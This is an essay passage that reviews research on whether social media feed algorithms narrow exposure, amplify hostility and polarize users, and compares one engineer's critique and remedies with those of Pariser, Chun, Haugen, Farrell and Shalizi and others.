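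Other models support the opposite conclusion. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, confirmation bias polarizes agents even without filtering, and filtering makes the division faster and deeper. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius's model is closer to Smith's argument because it includes a platform that designs its own algorithm. The platform tends to connect like-minded users to maximize engagement. In work cited in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on how the modeller assumes opinions change. Researchers need measurements of real users to choose between these assumptions.

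### Do algorithms narrow what people see?

Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in Britain for *The echo chamber is overstated* (2018). People who were interested in politics or used varied media tended to avoid echo chambers, and the researchers concluded that only a small part of the population was likely to be in one. The survey covered all the media people used, so it can't isolate the effect of a feed. Dubois and Renna (2023) went further in *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment*, arguing that neither metaphor is much use for describing most people's experience.

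A literature review published by the Royal Society estimates that 6 to 8 per cent of the British public are in partisan online news echo chambers. It also reports that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more diverse news. Researchers still disagree, partly because they measure different things. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. Studies of connections between similar users often found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of all the media people see tended not to. Both findings can be right, since someone who shares only left-wing posts may still watch the BBC every evening.

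Facebook's own data gives Smith more support. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), found that like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on the platform in 2020, although little of it was political. Users choose their friends and pages, so this finding alone doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They showed some consenting users the newest posts first. On Facebook, those users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The normal algorithm had therefore narrowed the feed somewhat, even if people still got news from varied sources overall.

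### Do algorithms amplify hostility?

The best evidence comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), an audit of Twitter, now X, that Smitha Milli and colleagues carried out in February 2023. They collected tweets that the algorithm had chosen for about 800 users and compared them with the tweets those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 46 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. Guess and colleagues found something similar on Facebook, where the chronological feed contained less uncivil language.

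*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation based on posts from X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a program that promotes engaging posts would probably promote political posts, including hostile ones. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. This fits a feed that promotes politics in general better than it fits what Milli and colleagues found, which was a feed that favours hostility within politics. Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies hostile posts, but they did not measure this.

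Amplification can also favour one party. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that in 2023 X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. Smith describes a different problem, in which each group gets news that suits its own category.

### Do algorithms change attitudes?

Guess and colleagues kept users on chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant effect on their issue or affective polarization. In another 2020 experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarization.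 These results count against the idea that a somewhat more mixed feed would quickly make people less hostile.

Piccardi and colleagues changed feeds more selectively. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. After three days with normal feeds, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down for some participants and adding them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough.

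The participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, but they took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the changes lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

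The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show how much X's own algorithm had affected them, because the researchers imposed a different ranking. In one group, that ranking cut the hostile posts people saw by 91 per cent, whereas X's algorithm may add far fewer than that. The results fit Smith's idea of information segregation less well than his remark that Facebook broadcasts hate speech, because burying hostile posts had an effect and reducing like-minded sources on Facebook did not. This comparison is only suggestive, since the platforms and years differ and the Facebook change also reduced uncivil language a little.

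Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real algorithm on 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. These users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off for those who had been using it had no comparable effect, and affective polarization did not change significantly in either case.

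The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may help explain the earlier Facebook results. X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. If Facebook users had picked up similar lasting habits, three months without the algorithm would not have revealed its earlier influence. But users who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default may react differently from everyone else. A shift to the right is also not necessarily polarization, because two people who move the same distance to the right stay equally far apart. However, the effect on views of the Trump investigations seemed to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which would widen the gap on that issue.

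### Effects on whole networks over years

Most of these experiments lasted weeks, while Smith describes a process that may take years. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the 2023 X experiment works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift faster than political identities. A seven-week experiment could therefore miss a slow change in how people see their own party and the other one.

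Another difficulty is that when researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends still see the old one and pass on what they find there. In Smith's own model, an agent's beliefs depend on what its neighbours pass on, so changing the input of a few scattered agents would reveal little about changing the whole network. People who write posts may also adapt to the algorithm. If politicians learn that angry posts spread further, they may write more of them, and both the experimental group and the control group would see them. The researchers would then find no difference between the groups even if the algorithm had made the entire platform angrier.

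Zollman (2025) argues that researchers need models because experiments on network structure are impossible at the scale of social media. A platform could run a partial version of such an experiment by changing the feed for everyone in some countries and comparing them with others over several years. But users would still have friends abroad, and an election or a war in one country could easily outweigh a difference of two degrees.

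## How Smith's argument and remedies compare with other critiques

Smith blames the reduction of people to a few variables, but other critics of platforms blame personalization, biased data, addictive design, ranking by engagement, or the assumption that similar people belong together. The disagreement matters because fixing one fault may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Personalization, bias and power

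The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble", the title of his 2011 book. He had noticed that Facebook stopped showing him links from his conservative friends because he clicked more often on those from his liberal friends. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who can filter their own news will mostly choose news they agree with. Sunstein also argued that like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to develop more extreme views, partly because they hear arguments for only one side.

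Smith shares their worry about separate audiences, but he fears that the profile fits the user too crudely, whereas Pariser fears that it fits too closely. A platform that described each person with a thousand numbers instead of ten would partly meet Smith's objection. It could also strengthen the bubble Pariser describes, because it would predict more accurately what each user wants to see.

Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil pay more attention to who gets hurt. Noble, an information scholar, reported in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography. In Antipode Online's *Authors reply* (2019), she questions the idea that algorithms are benign until someone pairs them with a database, because companies build search algorithms to profit from surfacing what people will click on. O'Neil, a mathematician, warned in *Weapons of Math Destruction*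 (2016) about models that are opaque, work on a large scale and do damage. The last of these conditions is close to the premise missing from Smith's argument.

The congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that people who don't fix the bias in algorithms are "just automating the bias". Smith responded on his blog in early 2019 that he agreed completely, but added that algorithms are also dangerous because of the "inherent way" they simplify and categorise people.

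Smith is right that algorithms can do a separate kind of harm even when the data are unbiased. Suppose a lender's records are fair and accurate, and 30 per cent of applicants with a certain profile fail to repay. If the lender refuses everyone with that profile, 70 in every 100 are denied a loan they would have repaid, because the profile doesn't distinguish them from the other 30. More detailed profiles would reduce this harm, though, and it is bigotry only if the refusals express or feed hostility to a group.

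### Attention and engagement

Critics of addictive design, such as the former Google employee Tristan Harris, argue that companies build apps to capture as much attention as possible. Smith dislikes one popular version of this argument. He used the term "neuro-bullshit" for a BBC video that explained phone habits through the brain chemicals cortisol and dopamine. He wrote that the brain releases these chemicals all the time, and that a picture of a cold beer tempts people in the same way without any neuroscience behind the advertisement. He blamed phone addiction on isolating lives that make "likes" and online friends necessary.

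Smith's objection removes the dopamine explanation, but most of the criticism holds without it. A company can make an app hard to put down without understanding dopamine, by testing two designs on a million users each and keeping the one that they spend longer on.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal documents in 2021 and testified to the US Senate. She criticised a 2018 change to the feed that favoured posts likely to draw comments and shares, especially among friends and family. Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change rewarded angry posts, and Haugen said the company held back fixes that would have reduced engagement. She objects to the goal that managers chose for the algorithm. If they trained it on users' later judgements of whether a post was worth their time, the feed would be different even though the profiles of users would be just as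 simple. The earlier audit of Twitter fits her account better than Smith's, since users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

Smith expressed a similar view a year before Haugen went public. He told The Purple Principle that he did not think the major companies were "deeply evil", but said the goals programmed into them might be incompatible with an effective society.

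### Wendy Chun on similarity and segregation

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a media scholar at Simon Fraser University in Canada, makes the critique closest to Smith's. In *Discriminating Data*, Chun (2021) traces today's methods to eugenics, as Smith does, but through correlation. The sociologist David Beer (2021) explains in a review that she finds prejudice in the procedures of machine learning as well as in the data, a point Smith also made in reply to Ocasio-Cortez. But her main target is homophily, and she argues that polarization is a goal of these systems, not an error.

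Chun explained the reasoning to Sonja Solomun in *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (2023). Most platforms have too little data about any one person, so they base their predictions on the behaviour of people "like you". Chun calls these groups network neighbourhoods, and they often coincide with race, gender or sexuality even when the platform records none of these. The most useful likes for prediction are those that divide people. In her talk *Why and how are machine learning algorithms driving polarisation?*, she says that liking Harry Potter is too common to be useful, while loving or hating the television comedy *Fleabag* is valuable.

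In an invented example, a platform has to predict which of two equally large groups a user belongs to. If nine in ten people in each group like Harry Potter, a like leaves the odds even. If 30 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second like *Fleabag*, a user who likes it has an 86 per cent chance (30 ÷ 35) of belonging to the first group.

That division is statistical and need not involve hostility. Fans of *Fleabag* don't generally hate people who prefer something else. Chun answers that shared enemies hold the groups together, in what she calls "agitated clusters of comforting rage". She cites Haugen's evidence that Facebook became more toxic when it favoured friends and family. But the same change also rewarded comments and shares, so the evidence can't show that similarity caused the anger.

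Her historical evidence is more specific. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 study of friendship in two American housing projects. In Hilltown, their name for a biracial project in Pennsylvania, they sorted white residents by their views on living alongside black neighbours. "Liberals" thought that the races should share housing projects and that they got along well in Hilltown, while "illiberals" disagreed on both points. Liberals over-selected other liberals as close friends by 43 per cent, and illiberals over-selected other illiberals by 30 per cent. White residents with mixed views showed no such preference.

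Lazarsfeld and Merton left black residents out of this analysis because too few of them held illiberal or mixed views. They never published the full report, and Chun says the figure for illiberals rested on fewer than fifteen friendships. They also coined the word "heterophily" for friendship between unlike people, and wanted to know when it occurs and when homophily does. In her chapter of *Pattern Discrimination*, Chun argues that network scientists turned this open question into an assumption. She points out that a standard 2001 review lists geography, family and work among the causes of homophily but omits racism. If landlords and lenders have kept people apart, a model that attributes the separation to preference obscures their role.

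This history concerns who connects with whom, so it is more relevant to social media than Spearman's ranking of schoolchildren. (In *Big Bro*, a review of Chun's book, the media theorist Alexander Galloway writes that eugenicists developed both correlation and homophily, but only correlation goes back to them.) Still, a recommendation algorithm doesn't need homophily. It only needs people who responded alike in the past to keep doing so, even if they never meet. It can even learn from opposites, because if two users have disagreed about every film so far, one user's dislike of the next film predicts that the other will like it. People with shared tastes become a neighbourhood only when the platform introduces them to one another or shows them little else.

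Collecting more data about each person would help with Smith's complaint but not with Chun's, since a more detailed profile matches people with others who are even more like them. Smith's explanation of feedback also depends on users simplifying themselves, while Chun's doesn't require users to change. In The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, she points out that refusing someone credit because of a prediction changes that person's future. She also cites a Chicago police list of people whom a program rated as likely to kill or be killed. The list did not reduce homicides, but people on it were 2.88 times more likely than comparable people to be arrested for a shooting.

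Smith, an engineer, wants caution to take "technical form" in algorithms that promote diversity. Chun doubts that technology can repair politics. She says that when a climate model predicts dangerous warming, people try to change the world rather than the model. She would likewise treat Amazon's abandoned hiring program, which marked down CVs containing the word "women", as evidence of past discrimination. Yet her position is close to Smith's, since she also calls for new algorithms that start from other assumptions.

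Chun condemns the differences that platforms use to sort people and praises the differences that people live with. Galloway asks how anyone can tell the two apart. The same problem applies to Smith's call for "true diversity", because an engineer who wants to mix audiences has to decide which differences count, and will probably write them down as a short list of variables.

### Division without engagement algorithms

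Farrell and Shalizi base their main argument on a thought experiment about an internet that stopped developing around 2012, with search engines and user posts but no machine-learned feeds. They assume that people mostly reason to justify what they already want to believe. Every day, someone who is dissatisfied goes online to look for a justification. With probability ρ, this person joins an existing group, and larger groups attract proportionally more people. Otherwise the person starts a new group. For large groups, the result is approximately

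share of groups with *k* members ∝ *k*^−(1 + 1/ρ)

With a million searchers and ρ at two thirds, the formula gives about 333,000 groups, of which about 14 have at least 1,000 members. If better search raises ρ to 0.9, there are only about 100,000 groups, but about 49 have at least 1,000 members. Before the web, people could search only among those nearby. If the same million people lived in a thousand separate towns of 1,000, no group could have more than 1,000 members.

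Farrell and Shalizi conclude that search and ordinary bias could produce self-reinforcing bubbles much like today's, though they accept that feeds may make things worse. The model explains how big the groups get, but it has no variable for anger or falsehood and would describe the fans of rock bands equally well. Its account of toxicity depends on the assumption about what people are searching for.

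The researcher Nathan Matias objected that "toxicity" has no agreed definition, that the model needs more empirical support, and that talk of polarization can become a way to avoid talking about racism and inequality. Farrell (2024), in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, conceded that the discussion of toxicity should have been more specific and that the framework is severely limited empirically, but did not concede that it lacks any foundation. A reader commenting on Farrell's post added that plain search also turns up contrary evidence. A creationist who looks up evolution will find plenty of biology, so the model works only if people ignore such results.

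Matias's point about racism applies to Smith too. Farrell discusses an article by Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, who argue that polarization may be a necessary outgrowth of efforts to achieve democracy. School busing in Alabama, for example, provoked bitter conflict, but Smith is glad it happened. A remedy that reduced polarization by discouraging such conflicts might leave the bigotry in place.

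If Farrell and Shalizi are even partly right, better feeds would solve only part of the problem, as Smith's own model also implies. Nobody can yet say how large that part is. Matias and Wright (2022) concluded in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that researchers cannot reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will affect each other.

### Smith's remedies and what has come of them

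Smith's first proposal is to regulate Facebook, Twitter and to some extent Google as media companies, because they send content to large audiences, even though many different people write it. He praises the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues until regulators dropped it in 1987. But the doctrine covered licensed broadcasters and not cable channels, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Fox News or MSNBC, whose audiences he says never mix. He also agreed when an interviewer said that the ABC network can't broadcast overt hate speech, but American law has no general ban on it, and networks keep it off the air mostly by choice. Britain has moved partly in Smith's direction. The Online Safety Act of 2023 put platforms under Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, but the duties it imposes concern illegal content and the protection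 of children, and it doesn't require political balance.

He also wanted platforms to offer a less personalized feed as a public service. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to this, since it has required the largest platforms since August 2023 to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach and to stop its apps from switching users back. But the rule helps only people who choose the option, and a feed without profiling can still be one-sided, for example if it shows the newest posts from a user's friends and all of those friends are on the left.

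Smith had a more ambitious idea, a feed that would show people "news that you don't usually want". To pick such news for each person, a platform would need a profile of what that person usually wants. Without profiles, it could only show everybody the same news, as a broadcaster does. Smith's 2018 advice to withhold data on religion, politics and other personal matters from Facebook therefore suits a shared feed but would hamper a personalized one. The Digital Services Act now bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles built on such sensitive data, but platforms can still rank feeds by clicks.

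Smith also asks users to read articles before sharing them, to add a thoughtful comment, and to get to know the authors. Twitter began testing a prompt to read first in June 2020, two months before his interview, and reported that people who saw it opened articles 40 per cent more often. That figure does not measure whether they became less hostile.

### Does mixing audiences work?

Smith's most contested advice is to unblock people who merely disagree, while keeping trolls and abusers blocked. He says "our studies have definitely shown" that opening up connections lets information flow to the user and beyond. In the published model, adding neighbours reduces polarization, but most agents accept whatever information they receive.

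Real people may not become less polarized when they see opposing views. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of these users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats who received it moved 0.02 points to the left, which could easily be chance.

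Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the account had no effect on people who paid only partial attention. The researchers could not tell why Republicans moved. Seeing more politics of any kind might have caused the shift, or a dislike of elites might have.

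The result counts against a feed of unwanted news, which would resemble what the participants got. It counts less against Smith's advice about unblocking, since hearing from an acquaintance who disagrees is different from receiving a stream of politicians. It also doesn't measure dislike of the other party. Ro'ee Levy did measure that in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021). He invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and those who did became less negative towards the opposing party, though their political opinions did not change. Mixing may therefore reduce affective polarization more than issue polarization. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed users fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they subscribed, which supports Smith's suspicion of the ranking.

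A newer approach promotes content that people on both sides approve of. X uses it to decide which notes written by users should appear beneath misleading posts, and Meta adopted the method in the United States in 2025. Leaving out some details, the program fits this formula to users' ratings:

rating = rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

Suppose 80 left-wing and 20 right-wing users rate two notes. Ninety per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right find the first note helpful, which gives it 74 votes. The second gets 65 per cent from each side, or 65 votes. The first note would win a simple count. If the two sides have positions +1 and −1 and everyone is equally generous, the formula splits the first note's ratings into 0.5 + 0.4 on the left and 0.5 − 0.4 on the right, so its quality is 0.5. The second note ranks higher because its quality is 0.65.

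The last term of the formula is the dot product from the recommendation algorithm, with one number for each person. X has to reduce each user to a position on a single axis to find what people at both ends accept. Smith distrusts this kind of simplification, yet the method may be the best existing example of the diversity-promoting algorithm he asked for. It may therefore also be a counterexample to his claim that simplification is the source of the trouble.

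Researchers have since tried similar ideas on whole feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 adult social media users, recruited through survey companies between July and October 2024. It compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives. One replaced posts about political and social issues with others likely to win approval across divides, and another added news. The experiment reduced polarization without reducing engagement, which weakens the assumption that platforms must divide people to make money. But the alternatives changed feeds in different ways, so we can't credit the overall result to cross-divide approval alone.
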